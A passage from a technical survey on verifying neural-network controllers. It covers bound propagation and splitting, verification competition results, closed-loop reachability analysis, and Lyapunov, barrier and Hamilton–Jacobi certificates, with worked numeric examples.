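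Splitting the range of x at zero is enough to get the exact answer in the example. For x in [0, 1], the first neuron is on and the second is off, so x(1) = 1.2x − x = 0.2x, which lies in [0, 0.2]. For x in [−1, 0], the states are reversed and x(1) is again 0.2x, which lies in [−0.2, 0]. Together these give [−0.2, 0.2]. Linear relaxation needs two pieces here to prove a limit of 0.25, while intervals need 40.

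With several inputs, the tool must also choose which one to cut. The naive rule cuts the widest. A better rule multiplies each input's width by the size of its coefficient in the current linear bound and cuts the input with the largest product. Suppose the bound is 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ and the widths are 1 and 10. The naive rule cuts x₂, but the second rule cuts x₁ because x₁ contributes 3 to the uncertainty and x₂ only 1. Li and colleagues usually prefer the second rule, though it does not always help. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once.

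Cutting input ranges works well for a controller with a handful of inputs but badly for an image with thousands, so tools split neurons into on and off cases instead. Each case adds a constraint, which α,β-CROWN brings into the bound using multipliers, the β in its name. Suppose the tool assumes that the first neuron in the example is on, which means x ≥ 0, but leaves the second neuron's lines unchanged. The upper bound becomes −0.3x + 0.5, which reaches 0.8 at x = −1, an input that the assumption rules out. Since x ≥ 0, the tool can add βx for any β ≥ 0 and the bound stays valid. With β = 0.3, the x terms cancel and the bound falls to 0.5.

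Using the constraint to shrink the box gives an even tighter bound. If x lies in [0, 1], the second neuron must be off, and the bound drops to 0.2. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues developed a general method for this kind of clipping in *Clip-and-Verify*. In Kaulen and colleagues' competition report, the α,β-CROWN team says the method cut both problem size and running time by more than half when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a controller settles.

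α,β-CROWN starts with a gradient-based search for a counterexample, since finding one ends the work immediately. If that fails, it computes bounds without splitting, and it begins to split only if those are inconclusive. It keeps searching for counterexamples in the smaller boxes too.

### Smooth functions

Many controllers use smooth activations such as tanh, and many plants contain sines or products. The same backward calculation works for these as long as each operation can be bounded by one line from below and another from above. For sin(z) with z between 0 and π, the curve bends downwards, so the line joining its endpoints lies below it and a tangent lies above it.

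If x and y are both between 0 and 1, their product satisfies xy ≥ 0, xy ≥ x + y − 1, xy ≤ x and xy ≤ y. At x = y = 0.5, these inequalities allow any value from 0 to 0.5, while the true value is 0.25. Halving the ranges of both x and y reduces the largest gap between the bounds to a quarter of its original size.

Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero removes the gap between the function and its bounds, while each split of a smooth function's range shrinks the gap but never closes it. Splitting will eventually prove a property that holds with some margin, but it may run forever on one that holds with no margin.

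### What the competitions measured

VNN-COMP has compared open-loop verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on cloud machines that cost the same. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

In 2025 the main track had 16 benchmarks with 2,699 problems. The 2026 edition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the main-track results for selected tools. It has two counts of wrong answers for 2025, the first if a counterexample had to violate the property exactly and the second if the judges allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The 2026 counts of wrong answers also include answers without a valid counterexample.

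| Tool | Main method | Solved 2025 | Wrong 2025 | Solved 2026 | Wrong 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear relaxation, splitting | 2,575 | 0 / 0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | mixture of methods | – | – | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, splitting | 2,092 | 0 / 2 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search | 2,437 | 5 / 17 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | star sets | 1,101 | 0 / 19 | 1,991 | 0 |
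| CORA | zonotopes, splitting | 1,872 | 2 / 20 | 1,776 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | linear relaxation, no splitting | – | – | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | star sets | 1,596 | 0 / 0 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | sampling | 1,439 | 55 / 437 | 559 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN won both years and solved about 95 per cent of the problems in 2025 and 94 per cent in 2026. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, is the work of a team at Stony Brook University that had the AI coding agent Claude Code write it over two months.

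SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that does no splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Part of the gap is due to SuperSimple producing results on only 17 benchmarks. Still, a simple gradient search seems to find most of the counterexamples, while most of the proofs need more than one round of bounds.

A zero in the "wrong" columns is only limited evidence that a tool is sound, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer and notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The 2025 edition included 50 problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18. These proofs counted as correct under the strict scoring but wrong under the tolerant scoring. SobolBox's "proofs" come from sampling and are unsound by design, as its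 developer acknowledges.

If the judges loosen the limits on the input, a tool can report a "counterexample" that lies outside the original limits, even though the property holds within them. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore required inputs to satisfy the limits exactly. A counterexample whose output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earned points, but it did not count against a tool that had reported a proof.

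### Size and difficulty

The networks in the 2025 competition ranged from a few hundred to 138 million parameters, but parameter count is a poor predictor of difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for the largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, though some of these problems allowed only a single pixel to change. It solved 125 of the 200 problems for two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. The transformer problems were hard partly because their proposers had removed images that a simple attack or a simple bound could settle.

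The number of neurons that can be either on or off matters more. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more such neurons. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78 per cent of the benchmark's problems, and no other tool solved more than 35 per cent.

The size of the input region matters too. Controllers are usually small. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. But in the cersyve benchmark, which combines controllers, plants and safety certificates in networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, the property must hold across the entire state space. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, NeuralSAT 10, PyRAT 8 and NNV 3. CORA solved 11 and got one wrong.

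Even the best tools can fail on networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results on 60,000 verification problems for six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of the problems undecided. For one type of classifier, it left 6.6 per cent undecided with the standard network and 14.3 per cent with a wider version.

### Choosing a verifier

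Exact methods are often practical for small ReLU networks with few inputs. nnenum, which uses star sets and runs without a graphics processor, solved every ACAS Xu problem in 2025, many of them in about two seconds each. NNV can also compute the complete set of inputs that violate a property, which is more useful for repairing a controller than a single counterexample. Mixed-integer programming also suits small networks, especially after a linear relaxation has narrowed the range of each neuron. nnenum gave 58 wrong answers in 2026, so it is worth confirming an important result with a second tool.

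Fewer tools are available for networks with tanh or sigmoid activations, or for plant models that contain sines and products, because nnenum and several others handle only ReLU networks. α,β-CROWN supports the widest range of operations among the tools described here, and PyRAT also handles several smooth activations. If the state has only a few dimensions, dividing the input box is usually the right way to split the problem.

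Large networks, such as those that steer from camera images, need linear relaxation on a graphics processor and splitting on neurons. Running the bounds without splitting is a useful first step because it takes little time and shows how far the property is from being proved. NNV also offers a statistical method for networks too large for its other techniques, but it gives only a probabilistic guarantee. In 2025, NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 problems on large image classifiers, and the tolerant scoring counted 19 of those proofs as wrong.

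Engineers have been able to call α,β-CROWN from MATLAB since the 2026a release, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates this on the ACAS Xu properties. A property that compares two evaluations of the network, such as "a larger input never gives a smaller output", needs a tool that reads version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format. The first version, which Ladner and colleagues call insufficiently expressive, could not express such properties directly.

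## Following the closed loop over a fixed time

A bound on the network covers a single decision. To prove a closed loop safe for ten seconds, a tool has to propagate that bound through the plant and back into the network at every control step. Researchers call this forward reachability analysis. It produces a sequence of sets that together contain every state the loop can reach within the time limit.

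### One control period at a time

Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe the procedure that most tools follow. It begins with the set of starting states and repeats four steps:

1. Compute a set that contains every action the network can choose in the current set of states.
2. Compute a set that contains every state the plant can pass through during one control period under any of those actions.
3. Check that this set contains no unsafe state.
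4. Take the states that are possible at the end of the period as the next current set.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, prove by induction that such a procedure is sound. The first set is the starting set. If the set at one step contains every state the loop can be in, the next set contains every successor of those states. Each set therefore contains every state the loop can reach at that step, though it may also contain states the loop can't reach.

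Step 2 has to cover the whole control period, because the plant could cross a limit and return before the period ends. Tools do this by choosing a trial range and confirming that no run leaves it during the period. For example, if the plant x′ = −x starts between 0.9 and 1 and the period is 0.1, the trial range could be 0.8 to 1. Inside that range, the state falls at a rate between 0.8 and 1, so it never rises and drops by at most 0.1 during the period. Every run therefore stays inside the range for the whole period. The argument is not circular, because a run would have to move through the range to leave it, and the rates inside are too small to carry it out in time. Sets like this one, joined end to end, form a flowpipe.

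### How sets keep or lose the link between state and control

The easiest way to build a closed-loop tool is to couple a network verifier to an existing tool for differential equations. The verifier computes a range of actions, and the other tool uses it to compute a range of states. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out that the combination is sound if both parts are, but that the two ranges do not record which action belongs to which state. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early combinations of this kind frequently produced large over-approximation errors. How much of the link between states and actions a tool preserves depends on how it describes its sets.

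**Boxes** keep no link at all, not even between the state variables. For example, a plant with two state variables might turn every state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step. A square of starting states then turns without changing size. But the smallest upright box around the turned square is 1.41 times as wide as the square, and at the next step the tool turns that box and encloses it again. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, while the computed box is 16 times as wide. Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect.

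**Zonotopes** avoid it, because rotating the set only changes the coefficients of their shared variables. In the one-number example, the starting state is x = a. The network's action is u = −a + 0.25b + 0.25c, where b and c stand for the errors in enclosing the two neurons. Because the state and the action share a, the next state is 0.2a + 0.25b + 0.25c. However, a zonotope keeps only the linear part of the relationship between the state and the action.

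**Polynomial zonotopes** also allow powers and products of the shared variables. They can describe the curve of all points (a, a²) exactly, while an ordinary zonotope must enclose it in a much larger area. Sums and products of polynomial zonotopes are also polynomial zonotopes, so a plant built from these operations adds no error. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) applied them to neural networks because network output sets usually have complicated shapes that convex sets often enclose too loosely.

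In the example, a quadratic enclosure of each neuron reduces its error from ±0.25 to ±0.0625. The quadratic terms of the two neurons cancel, which leaves x(1) = 0.2a with an error of at most 0.125. The resulting range for x(1) has a half-width of 0.325, compared with 0.7 for the ordinary zonotope.

**Taylor models** consist of a polynomial and an interval that bounds the remaining error. For x between −1 and 1, sin x equals x − x³/6 with an error of at most 0.0084. A tool that has to bound x − sin x can cancel the two x terms and get ±0.175, close to the true range of ±0.159. Interval arithmetic gives ±1.84. In a closed loop, the polynomial expresses the current state in terms of the starting state. The action depends on the same starting state, so the tool can keep track of how state and action are related. Polynomials in many variables have many terms, which makes them slow to compute with.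 To save time, tools move small terms into the error interval, but this discards some of the information about how state and action are related.

A Taylor expansion is most accurate near one point, but reachability needs a polynomial that is accurate across the whole set. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²), the Taylor series around zero converges only for |x| below 0.2. Xie and Alanwar computed enclosures of this function on the range from −1 to 1 with polynomials of degree 10. The Taylor enclosure was 30 million times as wide as the true range, while a Chebyshev polynomial, fitted to the whole range, gave an enclosure 1.3 times as wide. Controllers that blend two modes with a steep sigmoid function cause the same difficulty, which is worst where the controller switches between modes. The Chebyshev version turned some "unknown" verdicts into proofs, but it made no difference on plants described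 by polynomials. The proofs apply to a step-by-step approximation of the plant, so a proof about the continuous plant would have to include the approximation error.

Tools can also compute exact reachable sets by using variables that can only be −1 or 1 to represent whether each neuron is on or off. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses sets built this way, called hybrid zonotopes, for controllers with memory. Each extra two-valued variable makes the computation harder, so the user can limit their number. The method then ranks the neurons by how much area relaxing them would add, and relaxes some of them to stay within the limit. The paper also replaces the plant with a trained network, so "exact" refers to that learned model and not to the real plant.

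### Three steps of the example

The table gives the half-width of the computed set for the one-number example, starting from |x(0)| ≤ 1.

| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 3 relative to exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2.2 | 4.84 | 10.648 | 1,331 times |
| Linear relaxation, slope 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.343 | 43 times |
| Linear relaxation, best slope (0.7) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 16 times |
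| Quadratic enclosure | 0.325 | 0.106 | 0.034 | 4 times |
| Exact | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 1 |

Each method multiplies the half-width by a fixed factor at every step. For intervals the factor is 2.2, so the computed set grows although the real one shrinks. All the other methods have a factor below 1 and prove |x| ≤ 1 for any number of steps. Their overestimate still grows relative to the exact set, which would matter if the specification required the state to come very close to zero.

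The zonotope form shows where the error comes from. With slope 0.5, the half-width of 0.343 after three steps consists of 0.008 for the true set and 0.335 for accumulated errors. The first step contributes 0.02 of that error, the second 0.07 and the third 0.245. Errors from earlier steps shrink by a factor of five per step because the controller pushes them towards zero along with the rest of the set. If the controller corrected slowly, old errors would persist and add up, so such a controller can be harder to verify than one that corrects quickly, even with the same network size and tool.

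### Splitting the starting set

A tool can cut the starting set into pieces, follow each piece separately and combine the results. In the example, the cut at zero that makes linear relaxation exact for one step also keeps it exact for all later steps, because the state never changes sign and neither neuron switches.

Splitting helps intervals much less. They need 11 equal pieces to prove |x| ≤ 1 for three steps and 2,656 for ten, because each further step multiplies the width by 2.2. Splitting soon becomes impractical with more state variables, since ten pieces per variable make 10,000 boxes for four variables and a trillion for twelve.

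A tighter method therefore saves time even if each run takes longer. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the single pendulum benchmark. JuliaReach, which uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, split the starting set into 12 pieces and took 11 seconds. NNV, which uses star sets, needed 1,400 pieces and took 99 seconds.

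### Several steps at once

Putting a new box around the states after every step discards the links between state variables, as in the turning square. The alternative is to treat several steps as one long computation, in which the network and the plant appear once per step, and to bound only the final result. Researchers call the first approach concrete and the second symbolic. In the one-number example they give the same result, because an interval fully describes the range of a single number. With two or more state variables, the symbolic approach is usually tighter, but the problem gets larger with every added step.

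The tool CLIPPER applies branch and bound to this long computation. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, explains that earlier tools that pass sets from step to step scale well but lose precision, while those that encode the plant and the network as one mixed-integer program are precise but cannot handle large networks. CLIPPER bounds the plant's equations by linear functions, so that a graphics processor can run linear relaxation across all time steps. If the bounds are too loose, it can split the starting set, the range of a state halfway through the run, or any neuron at any time step. The paper reports significant improvements over existing tools.

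### Working backwards

Backward reachability starts from the unsafe states or the goal and computes which earlier states lead there. If the states that lead to an unsafe state include no starting state, the system is safe.

With disturbances, "lead there" has two meanings. Suppose a gust d of at most 0.1 in magnitude acts on the example at every step, so that x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) + d, and take the target |x| ≤ 0.25. From x = 0.7, the next state lies between 0.04 and 0.24, so the system must reach the target whatever the gust. From x = 1, the next state lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so the system may or may not reach the target, depending on the gust. States with |x| ≤ 0.75 must reach the target, and states with |x| ≤ 1.75 may reach it.

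If the target is unsafe, backward analysis has to over-approximate the set of states that may reach it, because a proof has to exclude all of them. If the target is a goal, the analysis has to under-approximate the set of states guaranteed to reach it, because the computed set can't include any state that might miss the goal.

Backward analysis is also harder than forward analysis because a network cannot simply be run in reverse. A ReLU that outputs zero could have received any negative number. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an optimisation solver to find the smallest and largest value each state variable can have in a state whose successor is in the target. These bounds form a box that contains all states that may reach the target.

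At first the box is very loose, because the bounds on the plant have to hold over the system's whole operating range. The algorithm then takes the new box as the operating range, computes tighter bounds on it and solves the problem again. It stops when a round shrinks the volume by less than about one per cent, or after ten rounds. On a benchmark with a rotating aircraft, this made the box about 200 times smaller in volume. The final box was more than 2,900 times smaller than the one from an earlier tool, HyBReach-MILP, and took less time to compute. The gap was partly due to the earlier tool often reaching its time limit and returning an unfinished bound.

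The most successful variant under-approximates the states that must reach a goal by sampling states from the large box and testing which of them reach the goal. It then fits a box inside the region that the successful samples span. Testing samples doesn't prove anything about the states between them, so a forward analysis has to confirm that every state in the fitted box reaches the goal.

### FaBRIC: meeting in the middle

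FaBRIC, the algorithm in the same paper, splits the time horizon between the two directions. To prove that a system reaches its goal, it computes forwards from the starting set for most of the steps and backwards from the goal for the rest. The proof succeeds if the last forward set lies within the set of states from which the system must reach the goal. A proof that the system avoids danger succeeds if no forward set contains an unsafe state and the last forward set contains no state from which the system might still reach one.

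Suppose the one-number example, without gusts, has to satisfy |x(3)| ≤ 0.2. Forward analysis with slope 0.5 bounds |x(3)| by 0.343, which is too loose to prove this. But it also bounds |x(2)| by 0.49, and an exact backward step shows that every state with |x| ≤ 1 moves into the goal in one step, so the requirement holds.

Akinwande and colleagues tested FaBRIC on three benchmarks adapted from the ARCH competition, each with three sizes of controller. At least three quarters of the steps ran forwards, because a backward step takes longer to compute. For the unicycle, a simple model of a car, 47 of the 50 steps ran forwards, mostly in symbolic runs of ten steps each. The table gives the times in seconds for the largest controllers.

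| Benchmark | Forward analysis only | FaBRIC, goal | FaBRIC, unsafe states | FaBRIC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA (a cart with a rotating weight) | 3 | 17 | 9 | 26 |
| Unicycle | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude control (a rotating aircraft) | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

The largest speed-up for a single property is a factor of 7.6, on the unicycle. But one forward run settles both properties, while FaBRIC needs two backward runs, so the last column is the fairer comparison. There, FaBRIC is 3.7 times as fast on the unicycle, but takes twice as long on attitude control and eight times as long on TORA, where forward analysis is already quick. The user also has to choose the split between forward and backward steps by hand.

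The published description of the unicycle experiment gives starting speeds of about 1.5 but limits the operating range for speed to between −1 and 1. This may only be a slip in the text, but if the program used that range, the backward analysis would have ignored faster states that could lead to danger. The range is worth checking before repeating the experiment.

### What the 2026 competition showed

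In the 2026 ARCH competition, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, CROWN-Reach combines linear relaxation of the network with Taylor models of the plant, and JuliaReach works as described above. The fourth tool, immrax, extends a method for plants in which a higher starting state always leads to a higher later state. Simulating such a plant from two opposite corners of a box of starting states gives the exact bounds. For other plants, immrax builds a larger system of equations, and running it once gives valid bounds in a fraction of a second.

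The table shows results that Sasaki and colleagues report for eight of the benchmarks. A dash means that the tool has no result.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | verified, 3 s | verified, 3 s | verified, 0.1 s | verified, 0.5 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 | verified, 9 s | verified, 3 s | – | verified, 66 s |
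| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | verified, 8 s | verified, 11 s | – | verified, 7 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | falsified, 7 s | falsified, 6 s | – | falsified, 2 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | verified, 5 s | verified, 3 s | unclear | verified, 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | – | unknown, 10 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown, 95 s | – | – | unknown, 7 s |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | verified for a smaller set, 227 s | unknown, 6 s | – | – |

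The controllers all have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, far smaller than the networks that open-loop verifiers handle. Network size does not explain which problems are hard. Three tools verified the unicycle controller, which has 500 neurons, in about ten seconds, while the quadrotor problem is harder even though its controller has only 192.

The quadrotor is hard to verify because errors can spread among its twelve state variables. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, which is why it took about a hundred times as long as CORA. JuliaReach found a proof only for a starting set that was a hundred times narrower in each of six variables, and so had a trillionth of the original volume.

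In CartPole, the controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The problem has only four state variables but 500 control steps, because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the computed sets looser. CORA was the only tool to verify it, and only after shrinking the starting set to 40 per cent of its width in each variable, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the starting states by volume. CROWN-Reach lists an undecided problem called "Balancing", which is apparently the same one.

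In spacecraft docking, the speed limit rises nonlinearly with the distance to the other craft, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this rule. A calculation from the published numbers suggests another reason, which is that the system can start within 2 per cent of a violation. The worst starting state has a speed of 0.396 and a limit of 0.403, so even a slightly loose reachable set crosses the limit. Halving the range of starting speeds, which let JuliaReach find a proof, lowers the worst speed to 0.198.

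A verdict can also cover less than it seems to. The unicycle model includes a small unknown error in the acceleration. JuliaReach treats this error as constant during a run, so its proof does not cover one that varies.

The competition report's results table lists "falsified" for immrax on attitude control, but its text says that immrax verified the benchmark. The 2025 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues contains the same contradiction, but its discussion says that immrax found a counterexample, so "falsified" is more likely to be correct. The confusion may come from the benchmark description, which forbids an unsafe region and then sets the task of showing that this specification does not hold. Because immrax assumes a controller that acts continuously, either verdict would apply to a different loop from the one the other tools analysed.

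The verdicts of the four tools barely changed from 2025 to 2026. JuliaReach became faster, cutting its time for one double pendulum problem from 40 minutes to 14. NNV did not take part in 2026. The published times exclude the time teams spend choosing settings for each benchmark. Chen and Sankaranarayanan, who developed one of the underlying tools, warn that different settings give vastly different speeds and errors.

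### VerticalCAS: when the pilot is part of the loop

In the VerticalCAS benchmark, networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. The state consists of the intruder's relative altitude, the ownship's climb rate, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. There are nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Every second, the network for the previous advisory scores all nine advisories, and the system issues the one with the best score.

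Such switching is awkward for set-based tools because the current set can contain states with different best advisories, and the tool then has to follow each advisory separately. CROWN-Reach checks at every step that only one advisory is possible. CORA and JuliaReach do not support this kind of system, so their teams wrote special programs for it.

At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending towards it. The vertical separation must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight verdicts:

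| Assumed pilot response | −19.5 ft/s | −22.5 ft/s | −25.5 ft/s | −28.5 ft/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the middle option | verified | verified | falsified | falsified |
| Always the worst option | verified | falsified | falsified | falsified |

At −22.5 feet per second, a difference of 1.3 feet per second squared in the pilot's upward acceleration decides whether the system counts as safe. Suppose the intruder is 129 feet below and the system tells the pilot from the first second not to descend. The pilot may then accelerate upwards at 8.05, 9.39 or 10.73 feet per second squared. At 9.39, the separation falls to 111.2 feet and then 102.8 feet before it grows again. At 8.05, it falls to 110.5, 100.1 and then 97.7 feet, which breaks the rule.

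"Always the worst option" means that at each step the pilot chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together. This may not be the worst sequence overall, because a different acceleration could lead to a different advisory a second later. With three options per second, there are up to 59,049 sequences over ten seconds, and the "verified" result in the bottom row covers only one of them for each starting state.

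The aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation, so the ten-second window ends 15 seconds before that. A violation in the window is not yet a near collision, and a proof of safety over the window does not show that the aircraft will be vertically separated when they pass.

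## Guarantees without a time limit

A proof that covers a fixed number of steps can be correct even if the system fails on the next step. Suppose the actuator in the one-number example, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), can push by at most 0.1 per step, so it limits the network's action u = −x to between −0.1 and 0.1. A run from x = 0.75 then passes through 0.8, 0.86 and 0.932. These are all below the safety limit of 1, so a proof of safety for three steps would be correct, but at step four the state reaches 1.018. The failure was certain from the start, because at 0.75 the plant drifts outwards by 0.15 per step and the actuator can take back only 0.1.

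An invariant set is one that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If such a set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the system is safe for all time. Without the actuator limit, [−1, 1] is invariant, because linear relaxation shows that the next state from any state in the interval has size at most 0.7. With the actuator limit, [−1, 1] is no longer invariant, but [−0.5, 0.5] is, because at 0.5 the drift of 0.1 equals the actuator's largest push.

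Forward reachability alone sometimes produces an invariant set, as in Kresse and colleagues' method. But the computed sets often keep growing or moving, and a proof then requires a different candidate for the invariant set.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function supplies such candidates. It gives every state x a number V(x), rather like an energy, that falls along every run. Write g(x) = f(x, π(x)) for the state that follows x in the closed loop. For a target state x*, the discrete-time conditions are:

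- V(x*) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 for every other state;
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), where κ is a fixed fraction above 0 and at most 1.

The last condition seldom holds everywhere, so the proof has to say where it holds. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN accept only boxes as input regions, and a box is usually not invariant, because runs that start near a corner may leave it. Li and colleagues therefore choose a box B and a threshold ρ, and have the verifier check for every x in B that

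V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) lies in B.

This condition makes the set S of all states x in B with V(x) < ρ invariant. If x is in S, then V(x) < ρ, so the part after "or" must hold. This means that g(x) lies in B and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) < ρ, so g(x) is also in S. Without the requirement that g(x) lie in B, a run could jump to a state outside B where V is also below ρ but nobody has checked what happens next.

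After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its initial value, so if V is continuous, every run from S converges to the target. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which runs converge to the target. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) calls a set like S an inner estimate of this region, because the true region may be larger.

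In the one-number example without the actuator limit, x(t+1) = 0.2x(t). With V = x², this gives V(x(t+1)) = 0.04V(x(t)), so V loses 96 per cent of its value at every step. On the box [−1, 1] with ρ = 1.1, S is the whole box. (With ρ = 1 it would miss the two end points, because S needs V strictly below ρ.)

With the actuator limit, one step from |x| > 0.1 multiplies V by (1.2 − 0.1/|x|)², which is 0.9025 at |x| = 0.4 and exactly 1 at |x| = 0.5. The check on the box [−1, 1] succeeds with κ = 0.09 and ρ = 0.16, and proves that every run starting from |x| < 0.4 converges. The true region of attraction is |x| < 0.5, and a check with a smaller κ could cover more of it. A check that required V to decrease throughout the box would fail, because x = 1 moves to 1.1.

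The verifier examines only one step, so its errors do not build up over time as they do in a flowpipe. Near the target, however, V and its required decrease both go to zero, so even slightly loose bounds make the proof fail. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance there or leave out a small neighbourhood. Their continuous-time version checks that V falls fast enough between two levels c₁ and c₂, and that no motion points out of the box where V is at most c₂. This proves that every run with V ≤ c₂ eventually enters the region V ≤ c₁ and stays there. It does not prove that the run ends exactly at the target, but safety rarely requires that.

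Invariance can also be proved under disturbances. Suppose V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ν for every permitted disturbance. If V(x) ≤ ρ and ν ≤ κρ, then the next value is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ, so the set V ≤ ρ is invariant, provided that runs also stay in the box. For example, let x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) + d with |d| ≤ 0.1, and let V(x) = x². Since (0.2x + d)² ≤ 0.2x² + 1.25d², the condition holds with κ = 0.8 and ν = 0.0125. The smallest ρ that satisfies ν ≤ κρ is about 0.0156, which gives the interval |x| ≤ 0.125. No smaller interval around zero is invariant, because a disturbance of 0.1 moves any state below 0.125 closer to 0.125.

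In simple cases, an engineer can guess the function V. Optimisation methods can search for a polynomial V, and a neural network can also learn V.

### Barrier functions

A Lyapunov function needs a target, and some safe systems never settle. The plant that turned a square of states by 45 degrees per step keeps every state at the same distance from the origin, so no Lyapunov function for the origin exists. A barrier function proves safety without convergence. In discrete time, h is a barrier function if

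- h(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state;
- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state;
- h(g(x)) ≥ λh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0, for a fixed λ from 0 to 1.

A run starts with h ≥ 0, and the last condition keeps h at or above zero, so the run never reaches an unsafe state. With λ = 1 the safety margin h cannot shrink, while with λ = 0 it can drop to zero in one step. For the turning plant, h = 1 − (distance)² works even with λ = 1. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, write the conditions with the opposite sign and require the last one at every state that is not unsafe, so anyone comparing certificates from different papers has to check the sign first.

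In continuous time, the last condition becomes h′ ≥ −αh for some α > 0, where h′ is the rate at which h changes along a run. Deep inside the safe set, h can fall quickly, but the maximum rate at which it can fall shrinks to zero as the state approaches the boundary, where h = 0.

A control barrier function instead shows that some permitted action can keep the plant safe. Suppose the plant is x′ = a(x) + b(x)u, and the action u must stay within a polytope, such as a box of steering angles and accelerations. Then h is a control barrier function if, at every state with h(x) ≥ 0, at least one permitted u gives h′ ≥ −αh.

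Only the vertices of the action set need to be checked, even though it contains infinitely many actions. Every permitted action is a weighted average of the vertices. Because h′ is linear in u, its value for that action is the same weighted average of its values at the vertices, which cannot exceed the largest of them. A car with limits on steering and acceleration therefore needs four evaluations per state, and a drone with four independently limited rotors needs sixteen. Li and colleagues build the maximum over the vertices into the function that α,β-CROWN bounds.

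The one-number plant in its continuous form, x′ = 0.182x + 0.912u, has only two input vertices, u = −0.1 and u = 0.1. For h = 0.16 − x², which stands for |x| ≤ 0.4, the rate is h′ = −0.364x² − 1.824xu. At x = 0.4, the vertex u = −0.1 gives h′ = 0.015, so the actuator can push the state back inside. For h = 1 − x² at x = 1, even the better vertex gives h′ = −0.18, so no controller can hold the state there.

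A control barrier function shows that a safe action exists for the plant and its actuators, but the network may still choose an unsafe one. A proof about the network has to check the barrier condition using the network's own action π(x) instead of the maximum over all available actions. Engineers also use control barrier functions in safety filters, which correct a controller's actions while it runs.

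### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest set in which a plant can stay safe. The safe states are those where h(x) ≥ 0. Each possible course of action from x has a smallest value of h along its run, and the value function W(x) is the largest of these minimums. If W(x) ≥ 0, some course of action keeps the plant safe.

A set is control invariant if, at every state in it, some action keeps the next state in the set. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) notes that such sets ensure safety indefinitely without depending on a particular controller. According to *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026), every control-invariant safe set lies within the set where W ≥ 0, so no other certificate can cover more states.

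The computation works backwards from the time limit. In discrete time, it starts with W₀ = h and repeats

Wₖ₊₁(x) = min( h(x), max over permitted u of Wₖ(f(x, u)) ).

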